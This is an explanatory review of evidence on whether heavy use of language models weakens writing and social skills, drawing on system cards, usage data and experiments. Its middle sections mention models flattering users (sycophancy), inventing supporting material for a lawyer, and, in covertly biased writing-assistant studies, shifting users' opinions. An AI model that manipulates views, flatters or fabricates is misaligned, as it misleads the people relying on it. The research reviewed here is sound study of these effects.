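# Overreliance on language models and the erosion of writing and social skills: evidence and arguments

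## What is the claim, and how could it be tested?

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes fluent replies to whatever a person types or says. People use general-purpose assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, mostly for practical tasks. Companies also use the models to build companion chatbots, which are mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Overreliance on a model means depending on it more than is good for the user, either by accepting its errors or by letting it replace practice the user needs.

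Many people worry that if they hand their writing to a language model, and bring it questions and troubles they would once have brought to a friend or colleague, they may lose practice and become worse at writing and at dealing with others. In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) argue that delegating writing to AI reduces practice in organizing thoughts and so erodes writing proficiency. They also argue that using AI in place of peers reduces practice in negotiation, perspective taking and constructive disagreement. The five visualization researchers base these arguments on what they have seen in their own work and classrooms, and they did not measure writing or social skills.

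### The claim as a chain

The worry is easier to examine as a series of causal steps. Language models produce convincing text within seconds, so people delegate to them. People then write less themselves and turn to other people less. With less practice, their writing and social skills weaken. Each of these steps could be false even if the others are true.

Fast, convincing output need not lead people to delegate their work. A student can ask a model for a finished essay, or paste in a draft and ask which paragraph is unclear. The first is delegating use, in which the model produces the text or the answer. The second is explaining use, in which the model explains, hints or comments while the user does the work.

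Delegating a task to a model does not necessarily reduce the practice that matters. Someone who has a model write refund requests may spend the saved hour on a short story, or might not have written the requests without the model. Similarly, a person who asks a chatbot about a tax form might otherwise have searched the web rather than called a brother who knows about taxes. Researchers use the term "social displacement" only when chatbot use replaces time with people or help from them, so hours spent with a chatbot cannot establish it on their own.

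People may practice a skill less without losing it. An adult who has written for thirty years might lose little in a year of delegating her writing to a model, and good comments from a model might teach a beginner more than the lost practice would have. Someone who chats less with colleagues may still be just as able to settle a quarrel. The claims about writing and social skills also need separate evidence, because proof that students' essays get worse would not show any change in how they treat their friends.

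### How the concern entered official documents

The *GPT-4 System Card*, which OpenAI published in 2023 to describe the new model's risks and the tests it had run, warned that users might become dependent on the model as they grew comfortable with it. This could hinder the development of new skills or even lead to "the loss of important skills". OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 still made up facts, and often did so more believably than earlier models, because its tone was authoritative or because the errors sat among accurate details. It expected overreliance to grow with the models' capability and reach, since errors would become harder to spot. It also suspected that the model's cautious phrasing could backfire, because users might come to trust a system that sounds careful.

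OpenAI gave no data on skills in that passage. Most of the passage concerns unnoticed mistakes, as do the remedies, such as better documentation and reminders to check the output. A model that never erred would remove that problem, but users would still lack practice and might well be more tempted to delegate.

The social half of the claim followed in August 2024, in OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*. GPT-4o could hold a spoken conversation and answered in about a third of a second on average, close to human pace. During early testing, OpenAI saw some users speak to the model as if they had a bond with it; one remarked, "This is our last day together." The company wrote that people might form social relationships with the model and need human interaction less, which could benefit lonely people but might affect healthy relationships. It also wrote that long exposure might shift social norms, because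 GPT-4o lets users interrupt at any moment, which would be rude with a person. These are separate claims, one about how much people interact with each other and one about how they behave when they do. OpenAI said the cases of attachment it had seen appeared benign and that it would study the matter further.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review written by international experts for policymakers, discusses the subject under human autonomy, the capacity to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. Autonomy depends partly on competence, and the report identifies a threat to competence in cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool or another person. Offloading frees attention for other things, but it may affect whether people develop and keep the skill involved.

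Their evidence for such a decline is thin, as they acknowledge. In one study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower some months after AI support was introduced, but this was a before-and-after comparison in a task very different from writing. In another, with 666 participants, heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a scale of critical thinking, but the participants rated themselves, and people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. A randomized experiment with 2,784 people studied automation bias, the habit of trusting an automated output over contrary evidence. Participants corrected the AI's wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. This supports the early part of the chain, where people accept what the model offers, but does not show that anyone lost a skill.

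The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes mixed results on social life. Some studies link heavy use of companion chatbots with more loneliness, emotional dependence and less engagement with people, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect. The chapter reports no measurements of whether users became worse at dealing with others or wrote worse without a model. The report's experts name the lack of long-term studies and of access to usage data as major gaps, and they warn that short-term adjustment to a new tool can be mistaken for lasting change.

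### How many people use models this way

Usage data show how many people are exposed. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated system to classify a sample of about 1.1 million conversations by topic. By July 2025, around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. Writing made up about 24% of messages by then, down from roughly a third a year earlier, but total traffic had grown nearly sixfold over the year, so the number of writing messages had grown about fourfold. Writing was also the most common use at work, making up around 40% of work messages.

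More than half of the writing messages asked for edits, critique or translation of text the user supplied, rather than new text. How much practice an edit displaces depends on how much of the writing the user still does. A user who reads the corrections and rewrites a sentence is still practising, while one who pastes in three rough notes and copies out the polished result has delegated most of the work.

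Only about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. But ChatGPT was handling over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, so 2% comes to some 50 million messages daily. The figure may also miss some relevant use, since a request for help wording an apology to a sister could easily be counted as writing. It also excludes companion chatbots, some of which have tens of millions of active users.

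Newer figures point to wider and heavier use. In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put the number of people using ChatGPT at more than 1 billion, with writing still among the three leading uses. People were more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task, a category OpenAI calls "doing". The category includes editing, so it mixes people who delegate their writing with people who improve their own. In a sample of accounts in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up and tried twice as many kinds of task. Such growth fits overreliance and plain usefulness equally well. OpenAI's running dataset, *Signals individual data* (2026), now reaches September 2026 but leaves out accounts that organizations manage, so it probably understates business writing.

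### Skills, performance and contact

The phrase "losing a skill" can refer to two different harms. Skill loss, which some researchers call deskilling or atrophy, is the decline through disuse of a skill a person once had, as when a journalist delegates her drafts to a model for five years and then struggles to write one. Failure to form a skill means never acquiring it because the model did the work during the learning period, as with a pupil whose essays have always come from a chatbot.

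The difference affects which comparison a study needs. Researchers can detect the journalist's decline by comparing her writing with her own earlier work. The pupil's writing may improve every year, but by less than it would have without the model, so to detect the harm they must compare him with similar pupils who learned without one, not with his own past.

A second distinction is between measuring assisted and unaided performance. Assisted performance is the quality of a person's work while the model is available. Unaided performance is the quality of their work once the model is removed, ideally measured after a delay and on a new task. A job application written with ChatGPT reflects the combined abilities of the applicant and the model, so it may be excellent whether the applicant's own writing is getting better or worse. Most claims about productivity concern assisted performance, while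 the claim about eroding skills concerns unaided performance, so both can be true.

Social skill also has to be distinguished from contact and loneliness. Social skill is the ability to deal well with others, which includes listening, expressing care, disagreeing, and repairing a quarrel. Contact is the amount of time a person spends with others, and loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. A person may have little contact and good social skill, like a night-shift nurse who sees few friends but listens well, or a lot of contact and poor skill. In the chain, contact is a middle link and social skill is the end. A finding that chatbot users see their friends less therefore supports only the middle link, and a study of loneliness measures something that is not strictly part of the chain.

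Language models may also weaken the social skills of people who see their friends as often as ever. Models tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which is known as sycophancy, so a person could get used to a conversation partner that rarely objects.

### A test that would settle the matter

Suppose a survey found that heavy users of ChatGPT write worse than light users. The model might have weakened their writing, or weak writing might have led them to use the model more. The survey results would look the same either way. An experiment can separate the two explanations by randomly assigning who gets the model, so that the groups start out alike on average in talent, motivation and everything else. If their scores later differ by more than chance would produce, access to the model is the likely cause.

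To compare results across different tests, researchers convert the gap between groups into an effect size:

effect size = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around the average. If essay marks have an SD of 10 points and the model group averages 2 points below the other group, the effect size is −0.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

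A decisive test of the writing claim would start by having every participant write something without a model. The researchers would then randomly assign some participants a full assistant and others none for several months. A third group could perhaps get an assistant that comments on drafts but will not write them. The researchers would then withdraw all the assistants, wait some weeks, and give everyone a new writing task, which graders would score without knowing which group each participant had been in.

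If a study skips any of these steps, its result could have another explanation. Without the first test, researchers cannot tell whether people lost a skill or never developed it. A one-afternoon trial is too short to show the effect of disuse. The wait helps to distinguish lasting change from the brief awkwardness of working without a familiar tool, and the new task separates skill from memory of an earlier answer.

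A test of social skill would follow the same schedule, but the measures would be harder to build. Participants could hold a difficult conversation with a stranger, and the stranger and trained observers would score how well they listened and disagreed. The researchers would record social contact and loneliness separately. They would also track how much participants wrote and whom they talked to throughout the study. If skill fell but practice did not, the model would have done harm, but not by reducing practice as the claim says.

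Such a trial would need many participants. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 16 ÷ (effect size)² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect. That is 100 per group for an effect of 0.4, 400 for 0.2, and 1,600 for 0.1. The trial would also be hard to run, because more than a billion people already use ChatGPT and few would stay off it for half a year. Researchers might have to settle for varying the default settings or encouraging one group to use the model, which would give a less clear comparison.

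### Why usage logs and small trials cannot answer it

Nobody has run this test at scale. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that the data now accumulating on AI use do not replace it. These data record people using AI to apply expertise they already have (the "stock") far more readily than they record people developing new expertise ("formation"). Fan calls this the "stock–formation gap". Both can occur in the same person, as when an experienced programmer learns an unfamiliar tool.

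Fan sets the problem out in a few symbols. Let Y be the immediate output, such as the finished essay. Let K₀ be what a person can do unaided at the start, and K₁ what the person can do unaided after a period of use. The quantity in dispute is the change:

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Usage logs contain the task and Y but not K₀ or K₁, so they cannot yield ΔK, however many there are. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published statistics drawn from over four million conversations. In a separate set of 574,740 student conversations, it classed nearly half as "direct" requests, where the student gives an instruction and takes the output with little engagement. Some of those students were presumably skipping the work, while others may have been checking an answer they had already reached. Fan is concerned mainly with learners, but the same limitation applies to skill loss, since a log of a veteran editor's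 requests doesn't show whether she can still edit alone.

Adding grades to the logs does not necessarily solve this problem. Fan reanalyzed a public dataset that pairs 181 university students' chatbot conversations with their course marks. The students scored far higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams where they could not. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so Fan could not attribute the gap to AI.

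Controlled trials measure unaided ability, and the better ones assign access to a language model at random. But most involve between a few dozen and about a thousand students or novices, using one tool for one kind of task. Their results range from clear harm to clear benefit, depending partly on whether participants did the thinking themselves or left it to the model. Even if a trial establishes that a chatbot lowered pupils' exam scores at one school, researchers cannot infer from it the average effect on all users, who choose their own tools and habits.

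Fan proposes joining the two kinds of data by following students who consent to share their conversations. The students would be tested unaided at the start, at the end and after a delay, and the tests would include new problems. An accompanying experiment would randomly vary whether the assistant gives answers, hints or feedback. Because everyday use is messier than a trial, Fan would plan for effects of 0.1 to 0.2, which would require thousands of participants. Lower unaided scores among students who delegate heavily would be evidence of harm if the losses grew with use, appeared at several sites and were backed by the experiment. Evidence of benefit would be equal or better unaided scores among students who do their own thinking, along with time saved.

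Fan presents this as a research agenda and does not claim that AI is eroding skills across the population. The agenda also focuses heavily on school and work. Only one of the thirteen entries in Fan's table of evidence is about a social skill, a trial in which 968 adults practised empathic communication. Researchers could link chatbot use to results from supervised exams at schools and universities, but these institutions rarely test social skills such as repairing a quarrel.

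## How could a fast, persuasive model weaken a writer?

Writing involves several activities, and a model can take over any of them. In the early 1980s, the researchers Linda Flower and John Hayes described three, which Writing Commons' *Problem-Solving Strategies for Writers* summarizes as planning, translating and reviewing. Planning means setting goals and deciding how the document will meet them. Translating, usually called drafting, means turning thoughts into words. Reviewing means finding weaknesses in the text and correcting them. Flower and Hayes also described a "monitor" to account for how writers decide when to switch between these activities.

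Suppose a woman's new washing machine has leaked and ruined her kitchen floor, and the shop offers only to repair the machine. Before she writes a letter of complaint, she has to decide to ask for a refund and money for the floor, which facts the manager will need, and whether to mention the rude man on the phone. Then she has to put this into sentences. Halfway through the second paragraph, she realizes that she doesn't know the delivery date, so she stops drafting to look for the receipt. This switch is an example of what the monitor does. When she rereads the letter, she sees that her request for a refund comes after an angry paragraph, so she moves the request to the top.

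How much of this she still does herself depends on what she asks a model for:

| Request | Planning | Drafting | Revising | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a letter complaining about my washing machine" | Model | Model | Model, unless she edits the result | Mostly model |
| "Turn these notes into a letter" | Mostly writer | Model | Shared | Shared |
| Autocomplete suggestions as she types | Shared | Shared | Writer | Shared |
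| "Correct and polish my draft" | Writer | Writer | Model | Mostly writer |
| "What is unclear in my draft?" | Writer | Writer | Model finds problems, writer fixes them | Writer |

These divisions are approximate. In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes later removed the monitor, planning and reviewing as separate parts of his model and added motivation. The activities also depend on each other. The woman noticed the missing date because she was drafting the letter. If a model had drafted it from her notes, she might have sent it without the date. Someone who hands over only the drafting may therefore lose some planning too.

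### Less practice, and less of the effort that teaches

A model could weaken a writer most simply by reducing practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem with industrial automation in 1983, as Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) note in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. When a machine does the routine work and leaves the exceptions to a person, the person loses the practice needed to handle them. A man who has let a model write his everyday emails for years might want to write his father's eulogy himself and find it much harder than he would have before.

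More effective practice often feels worse. The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for obstacles that slow a learner down but make the learning last. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) describes an experiment in which people learned formulas for the volumes of different solids. Some practised one solid at a time and others practised them mixed together. A week later, those who had mixed them solved 63% of new problems, and the others solved 20%.

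The difficulty most relevant to language models is having to produce an answer instead of reading one. People remember an answer, solution or procedure better in the long run if they generated it themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. Bjork and Bjork write that if you look up something you could have worked out, "you rob yourself of a powerful learning opportunity". By this reasoning, the woman with the washing machine would learn more from looking for a polite way to tell the manager he is wrong than from reading a model's version. But the experiments Bjork and Bjork describe concern tasks such as recall, movement, mathematics and recognizing painters' styles. None involves composing a letter, so applying the results to writing is an inference.

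The same research suggests that delegating some writing does little harm to a writer's skill. Bjork and Bjork distinguish retrieval strength, how easily a person can call up a skill now, from storage strength, how deeply it is embedded in everything else they know. When retrieval strength is at its peak, further practice teaches little or nothing. An office manager who has written hundreds of reminders about the car park probably learns nothing from the next one. Storage strength also slows forgetting and speeds up relearning, so someone who once learned to draft may regain the skill more easily than someone who never did could learn it.

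Difficulty can also be useless. In *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* (2016), Bjork writes that learners need enough prior knowledge and enough cues to succeed at producing the answer. Someone who has just started learning English may learn nothing from a second hour with a blank page. A model that suggests an opening sentence could make the task possible and help her learn from it.

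### Less checking

A writer who believes the model writes good letters has less reason to check the one it drafts. Some education researchers call this kind of disengagement "metacognitive laziness", where metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking.

Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used AI tools in their jobs at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of tasks. Participants said they had thought critically in about 60% of the tasks. They also rated, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that the AI could do the task. With other factors held constant, each additional point of confidence in the AI was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting any critical thinking. Each additional point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds.

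People with more general trust in AI were not clearly more or less likely to report thinking critically, but they did report less effort on several kinds of thinking. The share of examples in which participants said AI reduced their effort ranged from 55% for evaluating the quality of ideas and output to 79% for organizing and summarizing information.

These are people's descriptions of their own thinking, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that confidence in AI caused the lack of scrutiny. People may feel most confident in AI on trivial tasks, which need little thought. One participant who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional said critical thinking hadn't felt relevant. Participants also sometimes confused less effort with less critical thinking, but a person who gets a clear summary in ten seconds may think just as hard about what it means.

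The survey also suggests that people sometimes check different things instead of checking less. Fifty-six participants described extra work verifying the AI's output, including a lawyer who found that it invented material to support whatever point he was making. Someone who spends all day correcting a model's drafts gets a lot of practice at revising but less at planning and drafting. It is unclear how well she could keep revising if those two skills faded, because judging whether a letter makes the right argument requires some idea of what that argument is.

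### Expecting instant answers

A model's speed could itself weaken a writer. Someone who can always get a complaint letter in five seconds may start to find forty minutes of drafting unreasonable, although it was normal a few years ago. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, propose that AI shifts people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder and they give up sooner. Each use of the model would then make the next task feel harder still.

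Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people online for three randomized experiments. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solution, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. The AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the group that had worked alone. The AI group skipped 20% of the problems, and the other group skipped 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

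Part of that gap may come from how the researchers excluded participants. They removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a person who couldn't do fractions could easily pass that test with GPT-5's help. Exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the remaining control participants were probably better at fractions to begin with.

Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment, with 667 recruits, by testing everyone on three easy problems before anyone had an assistant. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when the AI group lost its assistant. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of the problems and the control group 77%, an effect size of −0.20. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, which was not a statistically significant difference. A third,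 smaller experiment used reading questions like those in American college admission tests. The AI group solved 76% without help and the control group 89%, and the AI group skipped significantly more questions, 8% against 1%.

The way people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and the few who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. All these groups had done about equally well on the screening problems. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who prefer to copy answers may also try less hard on questions that don't affect their pay.

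The experiments show that access to an assistant can lower unaided performance a few minutes later, but they don't show that changed expectations are the reason, because nobody measured how long participants thought a problem should take. Ordinary practice could explain much of the gap in solve rates, since the control group had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems and seen corrections for the ones they got wrong. In both fraction experiments, one of the three final problems was identical to a practice problem. The AI group may therefore have missed a chance to improve rather than lost any ability they had before.

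There was no delayed test either, so the effect might have disappeared by the next morning. None of the participants wrote anything. A person can finish a fraction problem by copying the one right answer, but someone who receives a letter written by a model still has to decide whether it expresses what she means. Making that decision might preserve some of her practice, or she might skip it too.

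### Accepting text because it reads well

A person who writes good prose about a subject has usually given it some thought. A language model can write equally good prose for either side of an argument, so a reader who takes good prose as a sign of thought will trust the model too much.

The best-known experiment on this, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), used GPT-3, a model that is now very old. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue the assigned side as those writing alone. In a survey afterwards,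 their opinions had also moved towards that side by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Laziness explains only part of the model's influence. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the model. The model had more influence on participants who rushed, but it also influenced those who spent four to six minutes on the post. Only 10% of participants called its suggestions unbalanced when its slant matched their own view, and only 30% did when it opposed their view.

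A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), describes two experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, ran with 2,582 people. Attitudes again moved towards the model's position, this time on other subjects, such as the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. The second experiment used the newer GPT-4 and compared people's opinions with those they had given weeks earlier, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The control group's opinions did not shift. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reported that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence. Suggestions that appeared while people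 were writing moved them more than a plain list of the model's arguments did, as Neuroscience News reported in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. The effect has held up over several years and topics, though the same research group ran the studies.

These experiments are relevant here because they show how help with sentences can affect a writer's planning. The participants never asked the model what to argue, but some of their ideas came from its help with their wording. Picking up an opinion this way is not in itself a loss of skill, and people also get opinions from newspapers and friends.

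In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues studied how this happens by having 19 people write with a similar assistant, then interviewing each of them over a replay of the session. They also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Many interviewees had begun with ideas of their own, but a suggestion would appear before they had finished thinking, and they would start judging it instead. One said, "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." In the reanalysed sessions, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because reading and weighing the suggestions took time.

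Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing". The writer judges whether she agrees with the suggested sentence, which is easier than working out what she thinks about the subject. Even a suggestion she rejects can set the topic, because she may go on to argue against it. In the interviews, one participant said they began to believe the suggestions because the vocabulary sounded like that of someone who had researched the subject. One described reading the first few suggestions in full and then accepting later ones without reading to the end.

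Participants mostly felt in control, since they could always delete what they had accepted. Three of the 19 found the suggestions constantly intrusive, and one, a trained writer, typed fast to stop them from appearing. People with firm plans may be harder to divert, in which case those with the most to learn about planning would also be the most likely to leave it to the model. But three people are far too few to establish that. The assistant was also an extreme case, since it was deliberately biased and interrupted people after a pause of a second or two, whereas a chatbot in a separate window waits until the user asks.

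### Mistaking the model's skill for one's own

Someone who sends excellent letters every week with a model's help may conclude that she has become good at writing them. If she is wrong, she sees no reason to practise and may not find out until she has to write one alone.

People misjudge how much they have learned even without AI. Bjork and Bjork describe an experiment in which people learned three sequences of keystrokes and then predicted how well they would do the next day. Those who had practised one sequence at a time, which makes practice go smoothly, were far too confident. Those who had practised the sequences in a mixed order predicted their results quite accurately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Desirable Difficulties* quotes Robert Bjork: "What we can observe is performance, but what we have to infer is learning". A language model could make that inference much less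 reliable, because it raises the quality of the finished work so far above what the user could do alone.

Writers could also underestimate their own ability. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of, and so give up on things they could have managed. Some workers in Lee and colleagues' survey doubted that they could check their own grammar or compose a legal letter, and accepted the AI's version by default. Another worker got negative feedback from colleagues on a document that ChatGPT had helped her write, and didn't know how she could have improved it.

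None of these studies compared what people believed about their writing with how well they wrote alone, so we don't know how common either error is.

### When a model could teach more than it takes away

The same convenience could also strengthen a writer, because a model can produce a good example of exactly the text a person is trying to write. If the woman with the washing machine studies the model's letter, she may notice that the refund request is in the first line, every date is included, and the rude man is left out. She might not have discovered this by struggling alone, and few people have a friend who will show them late at night.

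One worker in Lee and colleagues' survey did something like this when he had ChatGPT improve an important email, then went through its corrections one by one to see what was wrong with his style. He said that his later emails needed fewer corrections. This is one anecdote, and only 13 of the 319 participants mentioned developing their skills as a reason to think critically about the AI's output. Lira and colleagues have since tested the idea in experiments with cover letters.

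Whether a person gains or loses then depends on the balance between how much effort she puts in, how much she learns from it, and how much she forgets:

change in skill = (effort × learning rate) − decay from disuse

In an example with invented numbers, someone takes a writing test marked out of 100 at the start and end of a year, both times without a model. Using a model during the year cuts the time she spends writing from 40 hours to 20. Because she practises less, she also forgets more.

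| | Hours of effort | Points learned per hour | Points lost to disuse | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 40 | 0.5 | 5 | +15 |
| Model, and she copies its text | 20 | 0.5 | 12 | −2 |
| Model, and she studies its examples | 20 | 1.5 | 12 | +18 |

If a writer halves her effort by using a model, the effect on her skill depends on how much she learns per hour. If she learns no more per hour than before, she ends the year slightly worse than she began. If the model's examples triple what she learns per hour, she ends the year better than if she had written everything alone.

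With 20 hours of effort, she needs to learn 0.6 points an hour to avoid getting worse, but 1.35 points an hour to match what she would have gained without the model. At one point an hour, she would improve by 8 points and could reasonably feel that the model was helping her, even though she would be 7 points behind where she would have been without it. For a veteran whose learning rate and decay are both close to zero, halving the effort would make little difference.

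The formula treats effort and learning rate as separate, but in practice they probably aren't, because how much a writer learns per hour depends on which part of the work the model removes. The woman may learn more from each remaining hour than before if the model handles the spelling and formatting, but less if it works out what she wants from the shop and why the shop should agree.

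## What changes while people write with a model?

Studies of people writing with a model can show which parts of the writing it takes over. Researchers have recorded writers' brain activity, asked whether they remember the text and feel it is theirs, and compared the finished essays for similarity. These measurements describe assisted writing, although people often cite them as evidence that models make their users worse at writing.

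### The "Your Brain on ChatGPT" experiment

The most famous of these studies is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab. The researchers divided 54 people from universities around Boston into three equal groups. One group could use only ChatGPT, another could search Google without its AI answers, and the third had no tools. In each of three sessions, participants had 20 minutes to write a short essay on a question from an American college admission test, such as whether we should always think before we speak. They wore caps that recorded their brain activity by electroencephalography (EEG), and the researchers interviewed them after each session.

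After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group (83%) could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written. The Google group quoted about as well as the group with no tools. The ChatGPT group also felt the least ownership of their essays. Their EEG recordings showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in one part of the brain tracks activity in another.

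In a fourth session, 18 of the participants swapped conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users' brain connectivity rose when they wrote alone, but not to the level of people who had worked without tools from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues call the reduced engagement "cognitive debt" and suggest that it accumulates as people rely on the model.

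### What EEG connectivity can show

EEG electrodes pick up tiny voltage changes at the scalp. To estimate connectivity, researchers test whether the signal at one electrode helps predict the signal at another. If activity at the front of the head regularly follows activity at the back, they infer that information flows forward. A difference between groups suggests that people's brains worked differently during those 20 minutes. Researchers can learn little from it about exactly where, because EEG locates activity poorly, especially in deep structures such as the hippocampus, which is important for memory. The study's researchers list this as a limitation on the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website.

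It is also hard to say whether more connectivity is better. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna explained that high activity might mean someone is deeply engaged, thinking inefficiently or overwhelmed. Low connectivity could reflect either a change of strategy or lower motivation.

Even if weak connectivity did mean low effort, it would not measure ability. A woman's leg muscles do less work in a lift than on the stairs, but a recording of them made in the lift would not show how well she can climb. Sam Gilbert, a neuroscientist at University College London who studies cognitive offloading, told the science magazine Nautilus that recordings of people using AI show how they approach one particular task, and that he knew of no neural evidence that technology is harming cognitive skills overall.

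### Criticisms and the authors' response

The most detailed criticism comes from Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. The experiment had 54 participants, and they calculate that it needed about 159 to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That standard is strict, but even the more usual 80% chance would require about 100. Some comparisons of essays on a single topic used only two to four essays per group.

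The number of comparisons is also a problem. Kosmyna and colleagues appear to have run up to 1,000 analyses on pairs of electrodes. At the usual threshold for significance, around 50 of 1,000 tests would come out positive even if the groups did not differ. Kosmyna and colleagues mention correcting for this, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell how consistently the correction was applied. The results were also more mixed than the headline finding. In the beta band, one of the frequency ranges into which researchers divide EEG signals, the ChatGPT group seemed to show more engagement than the group with no tools.

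The quotation result may have a simple cause. Someone who pastes in a paragraph from ChatGPT and then tries to quote it is trying to remember a sentence she didn't write, and possibly a more complicated one than she would have written. She may still understand the argument. The interviewers asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test of understanding, but the paper gives no results for that question. Similarly, people who felt little ownership of their essays may have been accurately reporting that ChatGPT had written much of them.

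The fourth session matters most to the question of lost skill, but it is the weakest part of the study. Only 18 people took part, split between the two directions of the swap. They also wrote about a topic they had already covered, and the neuroscientist Adam Green told Scientific American that this may draw on different mental resources from writing about a new one. Stanković and colleagues found that the paper contradicts itself about who quoted better in that session. The former ChatGPT users did better according to the results section but worse according to the discussion.

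The experiment also can't establish a lasting loss of writing skill for more basic reasons. Although it ran for four months, the ChatGPT group was assigned only three 20-minute essays with the model, one hour in total. That is very little time for a skill to fade through disuse, particularly among students who were presumably writing other things for their courses. The group also had the model from their first essay, so nobody knows how well they wrote without it beforehand.

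By the fourth session, the group without tools had already written this kind of essay alone three times, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time. Their weaker connectivity might reflect that lack of practice rather than a decline from where they started. Connectivity also rose among the people who switched to ChatGPT after writing alone, the opposite of what one would expect if using the model simply made the brain less active.

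The press was less careful in describing the study, which TIME covered under the headline *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills* (Chow, 2025). Other headlines soon said that ChatGPT was making people dumber (Transformer, *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’*). In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (2025), Kosmyna and Hauptmann asked journalists not to use words such as "brain rot", "harm" and "brain damage", none of which described their findings. They said they had released the paper early to get feedback quickly, and expected other researchers to test the question with different people and tasks.

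Some of the confusion began with the paper itself, which in June 2025 described a likely decrease in learning skills. Its website now mentions only "potential changes" that need more research, but the stronger reading still appears in later work. In September 2026, *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, cited the experiment for "lingering effects" on unaided writing.

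### Voice and sameness

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that examined essays rather than brain activity. The researchers asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, however they liked.

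Of the 55 people who had the model, 28 used it to generate less than 40% of their text, and 12 of these refused to have it generate any. The other 27 were heavy users, who rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without the model did. The reported statistics imply effect sizes of roughly 0.5 for creativity and a very large 1.4 for voice. But heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as everyone else, and said they had struggled about as much to write them. So people who notice that an essay doesn't sound like them may still have little reason to write the next one themselves.

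The heavy users' essays also resembled each other. Abdulhai and colleagues converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and plotted the results on a chart. Essays written without a model were scattered widely, and light users' essays were spread out in much the same way. Heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster in an area where no unaided essay appeared. The plotting method can distort long distances, so the gap on the chart doesn't measure how much heavy users' essays differed from unaided ones.

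Heavy users' essays contained about half as many pronouns, which suggests fewer stories from the writer's own life. The share that took no side on the question was 69% higher than among people without a model. The model may have diluted people's opinions, but participants chose how much to use it, and those with no strong view about money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write the essay. The study randomized only access to the model, so the fairest comparison is between all 55 people with the model and all 45 without it.

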